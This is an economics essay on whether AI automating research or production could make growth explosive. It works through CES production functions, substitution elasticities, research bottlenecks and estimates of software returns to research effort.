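Suppose the elasticity of output is 0.35 with respect to research and 1 with respect to workers. Research would then eventually add as much output as ordinary work if it received a share s of one eighth of AI labour. With a research elasticity of 0.2, s rises to one fifth. Research now receives about one in 21, or 5%, of spending on human labour. Its share of AI labour would have to be about three to four times as large for research to eventually add more than ordinary work.

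Governments could push the share up, since they can pay for research without having to profit from it, but the return would depend heavily on which research they funded. Fieldhouse and Mertens roughly estimate a yearly return of 10% to 24% on defence research, compared with 171% in their preferred estimate for civilian research. They suggest that secrecy slows the spread of defence findings, and that most defence money goes to developing particular weapons.

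## When an input grows tenfold: substitution and bottlenecks

All of these comparisons assume that an elasticity stays the same however much the input grows. This assumption is reasonable for a 1% increase but doubtful for the increases AI might bring. A bakery that hires ten times as many bakers but keeps its one oven won't bake ten times as much bread, and the last bakers it hires will add almost nothing. How quickly the gains shrink depends on how easily bakers can substitute for ovens, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

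### A production function with bottlenecks

If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use σ percent more capital per worker. Cobb–Douglas sets σ to 1. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function allows other values:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Technology stays constant here, so we leave it out. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry. If σ is very large, one input can replace the other almost completely.

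Differentiating with respect to L and multiplying by L/Y gives the labour elasticity:

(1−a) · (L/Y)^ρ

When labour grows and capital doesn't, L rises faster than Y, so L/Y goes up. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, is below 1, then ρ is negative and the elasticity of output with respect to labour falls. The elasticity of output stays constant only when σ is exactly 1.

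### Ten times the labour

If we choose units so that K, L and Y all start at 1, then 1−a is labour's initial share of income, 0.6. Multiplying labour by ten gives

Y = [0.4 + 0.6 · 10^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so output becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. As labour grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/0.4, or 2.5. The table gives the results for other values of σ.

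| σ | Output with twice the labour | With ten times | With unlimited labour | Labour elasticity after the tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 3.98 | No limit | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.48 | 3.01 | 8.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.48 | Below 0.01 |

In every row, the first 1% of extra labour adds 0.6% to output. The rows hardly differ when labour doubles, and for smaller changes we could not tell them apart. With capital fixed, 20% more workers raise output by 11.6% if σ is 1 and by 11.1% if it is 0.5. The arrival of refugees in West Germany therefore provides almost no evidence about what a tenfold increase would do.

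When σ is low, adding workers also shifts income from workers to owners of capital. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in workers cuts the wage per worker by 95%, so the whole workforce earns less than half of what it earned before. The return on capital rises to 4.7 times its old level.

Such a high return encourages investment, so the ceiling is temporary. Once capital has also grown tenfold, output is ten times as high whatever σ is, because returns to scale are constant. Under the saving and depreciation assumptions used earlier for a doubled workforce, output with σ = 0.5 is 4.0 times its old path after ten years, 6.6 times after 25 and 8.8 times after 50. With σ = 1, the figures are 6.4, 8.2 and 9.4.

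Without better technology, land permanently limits output. If land earns 5% of income and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is 0.5, output can't exceed 20 times its starting level.

### The same formula in research

Researchers also need partners. Let N be the number of researchers and E the laboratories, instruments and computing power they use. Research input is then

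R = [b·E^ρ + (1−b)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites American and OECD figures in which pay is about two-thirds of R&D spending, so b is about a third. If the number of researchers rises tenfold and E doesn't change, research input rises 4.6-fold with σ = 1 but only 2.5-fold with σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.5, adding researchers alone can't more than triple research input.

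With a research elasticity of 0.35, a 2.5-fold increase in research input eventually raises output by 38%. If the laboratories had grown tenfold too, the gain would have been 124%.

Ten million AI workers still add more to output through research than through ordinary work. Even with σ = 0.5 and no new laboratories, their research eventually raises output by about 13%, compared with 0.3% from ordinary work. With 3.6 billion AI workers, the ranking reverses. Using them all in research eventually multiplies output by 7.4 if elasticities are constant, but raises it by only 47% if σ = 0.5 and there are no new laboratories. Ordinary work still doubles output once capital has caught up.

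Benjamin Jones considers the opposite case, in which machines improve without limit and people are the bottleneck. He supposes that machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at their present tasks. With σ = 0.5, the rate of progress then rises at most 2.25-fold. Unlimited machine work raises research input 1.5-fold, and because the machines now cost almost nothing, the laboratory can spend their share of the budget on 50% more people, which raises input another 1.5-fold. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the others need equipment such as telescopes or centrifuges, the limit falls to 1.44-fold.

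Economists call tasks like these weak links. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output no matter how abundant the others become.

### Which bottleneck loosens sooner

In ordinary production, the bottleneck is the capital stock of the whole economy, which can take decades to grow tenfold. Research needs much less equipment. The world spends 1.92% of its GDP on R&D. If a third of that goes on things other than pay, ten times as much equipment would cost about 6% of GDP a year, which is expensive but possible.

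With σ = 0.5, ten times the equipment and 300 times the researchers would raise research input about 28-fold and eventually more than triple output. That increase is fairly close to the historical 23-fold rise in American research effort, so the research elasticity is more reliable here.

Computing power is growing faster still. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in about two years. They also point out that investors fund most of this growth, so it doesn't have to wait for AI to raise output.

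But AI researchers may need more computing power for each experiment as the best models grow. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train individual models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that pace has continued (there is little data after 2024), the world's chips can run fewer experiments each year at the scale of the largest models, even though there are many more chips.

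More money doesn't always make research faster. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many researchers work on it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model repeatedly, or by finding training methods that reach the same capability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

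Research therefore has the advantage over ordinary production when equipment is the bottleneck, because a modest share of world output could buy a lot of research equipment. Ordinary production has the advantage if research has to wait for slow experiments, since firms can always build more factories.

### Estimates of σ for capital, labour and tasks

Most estimates of σ for capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a literature survey in which Sebastian Gechert and co-authors argue for an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval started from data on individual factories and got values between 0.5 and 0.7. Alwyn Young fitted a production function with capital, labour and purchased materials, and found about 0.4 to 0.5. Across this range, ten times the labour with capital fixed would multiply output by 1.5 to 3.

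These estimates include cases where firms respond to higher wages by giving a worker's task to a machine. Jones and Tonetti therefore reason that σ between tasks must be lower. They use 0.3, which is a major reason growth stays slow in their forecasts. The σ between capital and labour would be the right one to use if AI workers could do every kind of job, but the lower figure for tasks matters more if AI becomes very good at some tasks and stays poor at others.

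Computers provide some indirect evidence that σ is below 1. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. When σ is below 1, the CES function predicts that an input's share of income will fall as the input becomes more abundant. The data come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which may have pushed the share up again.

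All of this evidence comes from economies where the overall ratio of labour to capital changed gradually. Firms facing a tenfold increase in labour might invent ways of working that need far less equipment per worker, which would make σ higher than past data suggest.

The evidence for research is thinner. Benjamin Jones relies on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how the inputs of different researchers combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The inputs were complements in every field, and the median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But the study covered only human researchers, so applying its result to researchers and machines is an extrapolation.

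He also argues from his own field, economics. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, while doing it by hand would take him a lifetime, yet economics hasn't progressed at anything like that rate. A high σ between calculation and the rest of economic research is therefore hard to believe. But this is weak evidence about an AI that could also choose the questions and interpret the answers.

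### Researchers and computing power in AI research

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ between researchers and computing power. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies minimise their costs, σ is the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

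This method gave a σ of 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so the relevant input is the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimate then drops to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

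Suppose researchers' pay is a third of the cost of AI research, in line with an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite for training models. With computing power fixed, ten times as many researchers would raise research input 3.2-fold if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power (σ) is 2.58, and not at all if it is zero.

The two versions disagree in every check Whitfill and Wu ran, including one that used only DeepMind, which has the best pay data. When they measured the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves the estimate from above 1, which indicates substitutes, to below 1, which indicates complements.

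Another weakness is that they didn't observe how much computing power went to research. They assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power that year. A wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, in which case both estimates could be wrong. The second version is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

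Companies may also have bought more computing power because they discovered that larger models worked better, whatever the price. That would make the first estimate too high. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) made the simpler assumption that σ is 1. They set computing power's exponent to 0.2 because American research organisations spend about 80% of their value added on pay. This fits one long-run pattern well, in which computing power doubled roughly every two years while AI papers and patents doubled every ten, or a fifth as fast.

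Scores on AI benchmarks, however, improved much faster than papers and patents. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect this is partly because AI has taken a growing share of the world's computing power, while they assumed its share was constant. Their result is not independent evidence on σ, because they chose the value of σ in advance.

An experiment could estimate σ better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents instead of people to limit the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected doubling both to help far more than the separate gains would imply, that would suggest a low σ.

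### Running research in parallel

Research can hit a limit even when every researcher has a laboratory. The Jones equation has no such limit, but Trammell's (2026) report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds one that can rise as technology improves.

In Trammell's model, effective research input is the smaller of two quantities: the supply of researchers and equipment, and the amount of research that people know how to divide up, run at the same time and recombine. The second quantity depends on what he calls "parallelization technology". For example, engineers at a robot factory can test only a limited number of changes at once on a working production line, but could test many with an accurate simulator.

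He sees two obstacles in AI research. Many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding chips doesn't shorten the sequence. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

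What happens after full automation depends on how fast this second quantity grows. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual models still hold. If it grows more slowly but still faster than technology, growth can still become explosive, but later. If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

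Under the Jones equation, even the last case can be demanding. With the estimates from Bloom and colleagues for labour-multiplying technology and the number of researchers (λ = 1 and β = 1.86), growth stays constant only if research input rises 3.6-fold each time technology doubles. If coordination is the limit, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once has to rise that fast. In a field where β is small, such as chip density, the required increase would be far smaller.

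Nobody has yet measured how fast this limit rises. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them did, but this is a judgement rather than an estimate. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

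Ordinary production has no equivalent limit, which favours ordinary work when the number of AI workers is very large, even if laboratories are plentiful.

### When automation outruns the bottleneck

If the tasks that people still do are the bottleneck on growth, AI can remove it by learning to do those tasks.

In Benjamin Jones's model with σ = 0.5, infinitely good machines can raise the rate of progress at most fourfold if AI takes over a quarter of people's research tasks. The limit is ninefold if it takes over half and 225-fold if it takes over 90%. The limit quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. So if that share halved every year, research input could keep growing nearly fourfold a year despite the tasks left to people.

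In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. They similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in this model if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

Some historical evidence suggests that automation loosens bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks were automated and when. It also covers a period in which automation sustained growth without speeding it up.

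*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that can do more research tasks from AI that does more research with the same computing power. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, a fixed amount of computing power is spread over more of them, and each gets less. Benjamin Jones gives an example in which machines do half of all research tasks for a third of the spending. Even if they took over every task at their present productivity, research would speed up only 2.25-fold.

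The speed of automation is therefore central to the disagreement. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more compelling reasons to doubt that growth will become explosive. A 10,000-fold rise in world output, spread evenly over 80 years, would mean growth of only about 12% a year. They also argue that if full automation is possible, automating the last few tasks should have a very large effect, because it removes the remaining bottlenecks.

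Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they would hold back the rest. Automating a task also doesn't always make it faster. If AI ran every part of a five-year drug trial, the trial would still take five years unless someone found a quicker way to tell whether the drug works.

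## Automating production, research or both

The comparison so far took the AI workers as given, and output rose to a new level once capital and ideas had caught up. In practice, firms would have to use some of their output to build AI workers, so more output would allow more workers, who would produce still more output. Economists call an input accumulable if people can get more of it by investing output. Machines and buildings are accumulable but human labour isn't, which is why growth in the Solow and Jones models ends up depending on technology or population.

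To see what changes when labour becomes accumulable, let X stand for all the accumulable inputs together, and let Y = X^d. If people invest a fraction s of output and nothing wears out, then

growth of X = s · Y/X = s · X^(d−1)

Suppose X is growing 10% a year. Once it has risen tenfold, it grows 2.5% a year if d is 0.4, 10% if d is 1, and 20% if d is 1.3. Growth is explosive only when d is above 1. An AI that can do human work raises d, because it moves labour's share of production into the group of inputs that can be accumulated.

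For most of history, higher output increased the supply of labour, since more food meant more surviving children. Trammell and Korinek point to a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which population grows with output, producing the accelerating growth of the distant past. The acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries were having fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu count this pattern as evidence for the theory, though they acknowledge that economists dispute the ancient data.

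### Production alone

Suppose machines can do every job in production, so that output is the sum of what machines make and what people make:

Y = q·K + B·L

Here q is the yearly output from a dollar of machines, and B is the output of one person. As machines multiply, the human part becomes negligible, so Y is roughly q·K. If machines wear out at a rate δ (delta), then

growth of K = s·q − δ

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, uses the same formula in a model of automation. In its example, a dollar of annual output takes two dollars of machines, so q is 0.5. If people save 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows 5% a year indefinitely, with no new ideas or population growth.

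However, Erdil and Besiroglu put American output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at about $70 trillion, both in 2017 prices, which makes q about 0.29. The formula then gives growth of less than 1%. Full automation therefore leads to rapid growth only if AI workers are cheap enough to raise output per dollar of capital well above 0.29.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that each AI worker would need $15,000 of computing hardware and electricity. With a labour exponent of 0.7 and no technological progress, this implies a q of about 1.5, so saving 20% of output would produce growth of 30% a year before allowing for wear. If each AI worker also needed a $100,000 robot body, roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, growth would be about 7%. If all capital lost 30% of its value each year, as computer chips might, growth would stop unless people saved more. They note that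 saving 40% would bring it back to 30%.

Their figure also relies on AI workers needing very little equipment. In the model, output per dollar is highest when 70% of the capital budget goes to AI workers and 30% to everything else. This leaves each AI worker with about $6,400 of other capital, compared with roughly $400,000 for an American worker. Under Cobb–Douglas, each AI worker still produces about $32,000 a year. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.5 instead, the best mix has $50,000 of other capital per AI worker, and growth before depreciation falls from 30% to about 11%.

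A machine that can do any job can be worth building long before it is cheap enough to cause rapid growth. With a capital exponent of 0.4, adding one worker raises output as much as adding about $600,000 of capital, which is one and a half times what each worker uses now. The machine would therefore break even at about that price if it lasted as long as other capital, though it would hardly change growth at first. But Trammell and Korinek point out that technological progress keeps raising wages, so such a machine eventually becomes profitable even if its price never falls.

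If technology also improves the machines, q rises and so does the growth rate. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

### Research alone

Now suppose that machines do all the research while people are still needed to produce goods. Capital then takes the place of researchers in the Jones equation:

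g_A = θ · K^λ · A^(−β)

In the long run output is proportional to A·L, and so is capital. Substituting A·L for K gives

g_A ∝ L^λ · A^(λ−β)

When research is automated, better technology leads to more machine researchers, which offsets part of the drag from ideas getting harder to find. If population grows at rate n, the steady growth rate of technology, g_A, satisfies λ·n = (β−λ)·g_A, so g_A = n·λ/(β−λ). With human researchers it would be n·λ/β. Trammell and Korinek set λ/β to one third, so automating research raises growth in output per person from a third of population growth to a half. If population grows 1% a year, growth in output per person rises from 0.33% to 0.5%. Recent growth has been faster than both figures because research input has been growing much faster than population, which can't continue indefinitely with human researchers.

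The one third comes from Bloom and colleagues, who measured technology as TFP, so it doesn't match this derivation, where A multiplies only labour. The matching value of β is the 1.86 calculated earlier, not 3.1. With λ = 1, automating research then raises growth from 0.54 to 1.16 times population growth. Growth more than doubles, but it would still fade if the population stopped growing.

Growth could surge sharply before it settles at its new rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months for six years. Information-processing equipment takes less than 2% of American GDP, so research computing could grow much faster than the economy for some time.

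Suppose the number of researchers rises to ten times what it would otherwise have been and stays at that multiple. With λ = 1, β = 1.86 and technology previously growing 1% a year, technology grows 10% a year at first, 4% after ten years and 2.3% after 25. It ends up about 3.4 times as advanced as it would have been. To keep it growing at 10%, research input would have to grow almost 19% a year. The surge could still have permanent effects if researchers used it to invent machines that automate production.

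Research automation could also be explosive by itself if λ is greater than β in the equation above, which corresponds to a research elasticity above 0.5 (for research spending, with capital adjusted). Most of the earlier estimates are below that, but Ekerdt and Wu's ability-corrected figure of 0.56 to 0.64 is above it. Past estimates may also be too low for machines, because extra computing power can go into one larger system that considers more ideas at once, while people have to share results by talking and writing. For chips and software, λ/β already appears to be above 1.

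On the other hand, researchers learn a lot from what happens in factories, hospitals and shops. If progress requires such information, the useful output of even a very large number of AI researchers will depend on how fast the rest of the economy grows.

### Both together

When machines do much of the work in both production and research, ideas improve the machines as well as the people. A can then go back to meaning TFP:

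Y ∝ A · K^α

g_A ∝ K^ξ · A^(−β)

The exponent ξ (xi) measures how much capital contributes to research. It equals λ when research is fully automated. If capital grows in proportion to output, then K ∝ A·K^α, so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is explosive if the exponent on A is positive, that is, if ξ/(1−α) > β. A one percent improvement in technology eventually brings 1/(1−α) percent more capital, and each extra percent of capital improves technology by a further ξ/β percent. If the total further improvement is more than one percent, the process keeps speeding up.

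Dividing by β and rearranging gives a simpler form:

α + ξ/β > 1

The left side is the sum of α from production and ξ/β from research, and it plays the same role as d at the start. The table shows this sum for three values of λ/β. In the table, α is 0.4 before production is automated and 0.95 afterwards, which leaves 0.05 for land. Another assumption is that equipment accounts for a third of research when people still do the rest.

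| What AI automates | λ/β = 0.15 | λ/β = 1/3 | λ/β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Research | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Production | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Both | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.55 |

Automating production adds 0.55 to the sum in every column. Automating research adds two-thirds of λ/β, which is 0.22 in the middle column, where λ/β is one third. Of the two, only automating production takes the economy past the threshold there. Automating research would add more than automating production only if λ/β were above about 0.83.

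Once research is fully automated, growth becomes explosive if capital's exponent in production exceeds 0.67 when λ/β is one third, or 0.4 when λ/β is 0.6. Today's exponent is at least 0.4, so if λ/β is 0.6, any further automation of production would make growth explosive.

The values of λ/β in the table refer to TFP and the number of researchers, and correspond to research elasticities of about 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu for a λ/β of 0.6, but in these units Ekerdt and Wu's figures give 0.58 before their correction for falling ability and about 1.1 after it. At 1.1, automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth. Using the β of 1.86 here would be the opposite mistake to the one above, because it would turn 0.32 into 0.54 and make explosive growth look easier to reach than it is.

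The condition comes from Aghion and colleagues, who showed that growth could be explosive without full automation. They gave technology (A) its own exponent in the production function, which makes the units explicit. This exponent is 1 if A is TFP and equals labour's exponent if A multiplies only labour. Their published proof contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives a shorter proof of the condition, produced by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

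In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote the condition as λ/β + d > 1, where d is the returns to scale on all accumulable inputs in production. With the value of 0.32 for λ/β from Bloom and colleagues, d has to be above 0.68. If two identical factories make twice as much as one and AI can do all the work, d is close to 1, so the condition holds by a wide margin.

Even if a model predicts that output will become infinite in finite time, that can take decades. In their model with d = 1 and λ = 1, the growth rate rises by about 75% each time output rises tenfold. An economy that had reached 10% annual growth would take about 41 years to reach the mathematical singularity, and some physical limit would stop it before then.

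*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a similar feedback between capital and data. In its model, economic activity generates data, which allow machines to take over more tasks. Accumulating only data or only capital produces finite growth, but accumulating both makes output unbounded in finite time.

### Land, energy and other fixed resources

With land's exponent at 0.05, accumulable inputs in production have a d of 0.95. If technology stands still, growth slows only gradually as capital increases. Capital that initially grows 25% a year, net of 5% depreciation, would still grow about 19% a year after increasing a hundredfold.

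Steady technological progress would keep growth from fading. Trammell and Korinek show that if total factor productivity (TFP) grows at a constant rate, output grows 1/(1−α) times as fast, where α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. With TFP growth of 1% a year, raising α from 0.4 to 0.95 raises output growth from 1.7% to 20% a year. Growth then stays at that higher rate unless better machines also speed up research.

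Land and energy would matter much more if machines couldn't easily replace them, because growth would eventually depend on finding ways to use them better. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if output could grow only in proportion to the land built on, it could rise about 67-fold before habitable land ran out, which would take about 16 years at 30% annual growth.

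This is a good argument against an early physical limit, but it leaves out delays in getting permission to build, connecting power stations and opening mines. Erdil and Besiroglu give a 10% to 33% chance that slow expansion of resources or other inputs would prevent growth of 30% a year. They note that China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in single years, so 30% growth would require capital to expand twice as fast as in China's best years.

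### Saving

The growth formula for automated production is proportional to the saving rate, so people could slow growth by consuming more. Higher returns make saving more attractive, but they also make people richer in the future and so give them less reason to save now. In the standard model of saving,

growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) / η

where η (eta) measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. If capital earns 25% a year and impatience is 2%, consumption grows 23% a year with η = 1 and 11.5% with η = 2.

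Saving behaviour can halve the growth rate, but growth keeps speeding up if technology keeps raising the return on capital and η, the strength of people's preference for steady consumption, stays fixed. Trammell and Korinek find that saving could prevent this acceleration only if that preference became much stronger as people got richer.

Automation could raise or lower saving by moving income from wages to capital. Capital owners currently save more than workers, but some models assume that retired people own most of the capital, and they tend to spend it.

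### Work that only people can do

Under Cobb–Douglas, capital's exponent α can rise gradually as AI takes over tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, the tasks people still do limit output, and growth becomes explosive only when AI has taken over all of them.

Aghion and colleagues give an example of how nearly complete automation can coexist with ordinary growth. In it, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. People concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as making workers steadily more productive. With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year produces about 2% growth. In their simulation, machines eventually do almost all tasks, yet capital still earns only about a third of income because its products have become so cheap. Growth of 30% would require AI to take over about 15% of the remaining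 tasks every year, with enough new machines to do them.

People may always do some tasks because customers want a person. Trammell and Korinek cite a conjecture by Korinek that these could include childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and deciding what AI should be used for. If a fraction f of tasks stays human and machines become unlimited in all the others, output can rise by a factor of at most f^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The limit is a hundredfold increase if σ = 0.5 and people keep a tenth of tasks, and eightfold if σ = 1/3 and they keep a quarter.

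Erdil and Besiroglu conclude from such figures that a preference for human work is very unlikely to prevent a period of 30% growth. That seems too confident for the less favourable case. An eightfold rise in output averages 30% a year only if it takes no more than eight years, and the calculation assumes that machine output becomes infinite. After the rise, growth would again depend on how quickly the human tasks improved.

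The number of machines can grow rapidly even if machines can't do all the work that consumers pay for. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines, but consumer goods are produced by machines and people together, under a Cobb–Douglas function. If the capital exponent is 0.4 and the stock of machines grows 25% a year, consumption grows 10% a year, and workers in the consumer sector keep a constant share of its income. If machines were harder to substitute for people in that sector, consumption growth would slow while machine-building continued.

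GDP growth may then be a poor guide to how fast the economy is changing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of GDP, so factories, power stations and infrastructure could expand very quickly without equally fast GDP growth. New products complicate the measurement further. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) argues that we can infer little from theory alone about how fast measured GDP would grow after full automation.

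### Regulation

Laws can require humans to do some tasks even when customers would accept a machine. A rule that a doctor must approve every prescription has the same effect in these models as a task that AI can't do. Governments could also limit the largest AI training runs or restrict the data that developers use.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, with a 10% to 33% chance of doing so. Their main reasons are that countries would compete for the economic and military benefits, and that falling costs would make limits on AI training harder to enforce. They compare such limits to England's attempt to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving between the 1780s and 1840s. Smugglers got around the bans, and Parliament eventually repealed them.

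The comparison is more convincing for rules that try to stop a technology from spreading than for rules about how people use it within a country. A government can check whether a hospital employs doctors more easily than it can check what software somebody has copied. But a country that kept many rules on use would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and the difference could become large enough to create pressure to relax them.

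### If research has a speed limit

The condition α + ξ/β > 1 depends on the Jones model of research. If technology instead has a maximum rate of improvement, feedback between capital and ideas can't make output infinite in finite time. Automating production would still make growth accelerate, because machines would build more machines while steady technological progress made each one more productive. Trammell concludes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that the growth rate would then rise without limit, but perhaps slowly. In this case, automating research would only bring technological progress closer to its maximum rate.

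### What labour's share and λ/β contribute

In the comparison of one-off increases, labour's elasticity of 0.6 measured how much extra workers add to output. If AI workers can be built, it also measures the share of production that is limited by the supply of people and that AI could take over. If machines do all of this work, the share of production from inputs that can be accumulated rises from 0.4 to 1, or to 0.95 if land stays fixed.

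Automating production alone doesn't get the sum above 1. The rest has to come from ideas, and λ/β measures how much they can add once research is automated. Under Cobb–Douglas, λ/β is also the largest share of production that can remain fixed without preventing explosive growth. If λ/β is one third and land takes 5%, human labor could still account for at most about 28% of production. If λ/β is 0.15, that falls to 10%. A higher research elasticity therefore makes explosive growth possible with less automation of ordinary work.

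## When the research is on AI itself

Better AI software can do AI research, whereas a better crop variety can't breed plants. If a new algorithm halves the computation an AI system needs to do research, a company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns and have them work on the next algorithm. An economy-wide elasticity of 0.35 may be a poor guide to such research, because it comes from decades in which nearly all researchers were people and new ideas did little to increase their number.

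Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers.

### When the loop accelerates

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the number of AI researchers that one chip can run, and let H be the number of chips. If AI does all the research and needs nothing but chips to run on, research input is S·H, and the idea production function becomes

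g_S = θ · (S·H)^λ · S^(−β)

With a fixed number of chips, g_S is proportional to S^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1. Automated research in the wider economy had to meet the same condition to be explosive by itself, but the new researchers there were machines bought out of extra output, whereas here they cost nothing extra. The relevant λ/β is also the one for software, which may be well above the 0.54 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for technology in general when research input is measured by the number of researchers.

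Studies of AI progress usually call this ratio r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 12% faster if r = 1.2 and 16% slower if r = 0.8.

Progress therefore accelerates only slowly when r is slightly above 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 and calculate that, without other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. If software efficiency initially triples each year and λ is 1, the equation above implies that a tenfold speed-up takes 1.7 years when r is 1.9 and 4.9 years when r is 1.2. An initial jump in the number of researchers would shorten both times. But with r = 1.2, software would have to become a million times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and r could easily fall below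 1 before then as researchers ran out of improvements.

### Estimates for software

When progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Several researchers have estimated the ratio this way, including Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The table combines their estimates with others reported in Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) and in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

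| Kind of software | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given |
| Computer vision | 1.3 or 1.4 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | Not given |

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) made a similar comparison across several kinds of software and got a range of 1 to 4. These estimates are much higher than the economy-wide figure, though the estimate for chess is below 1.

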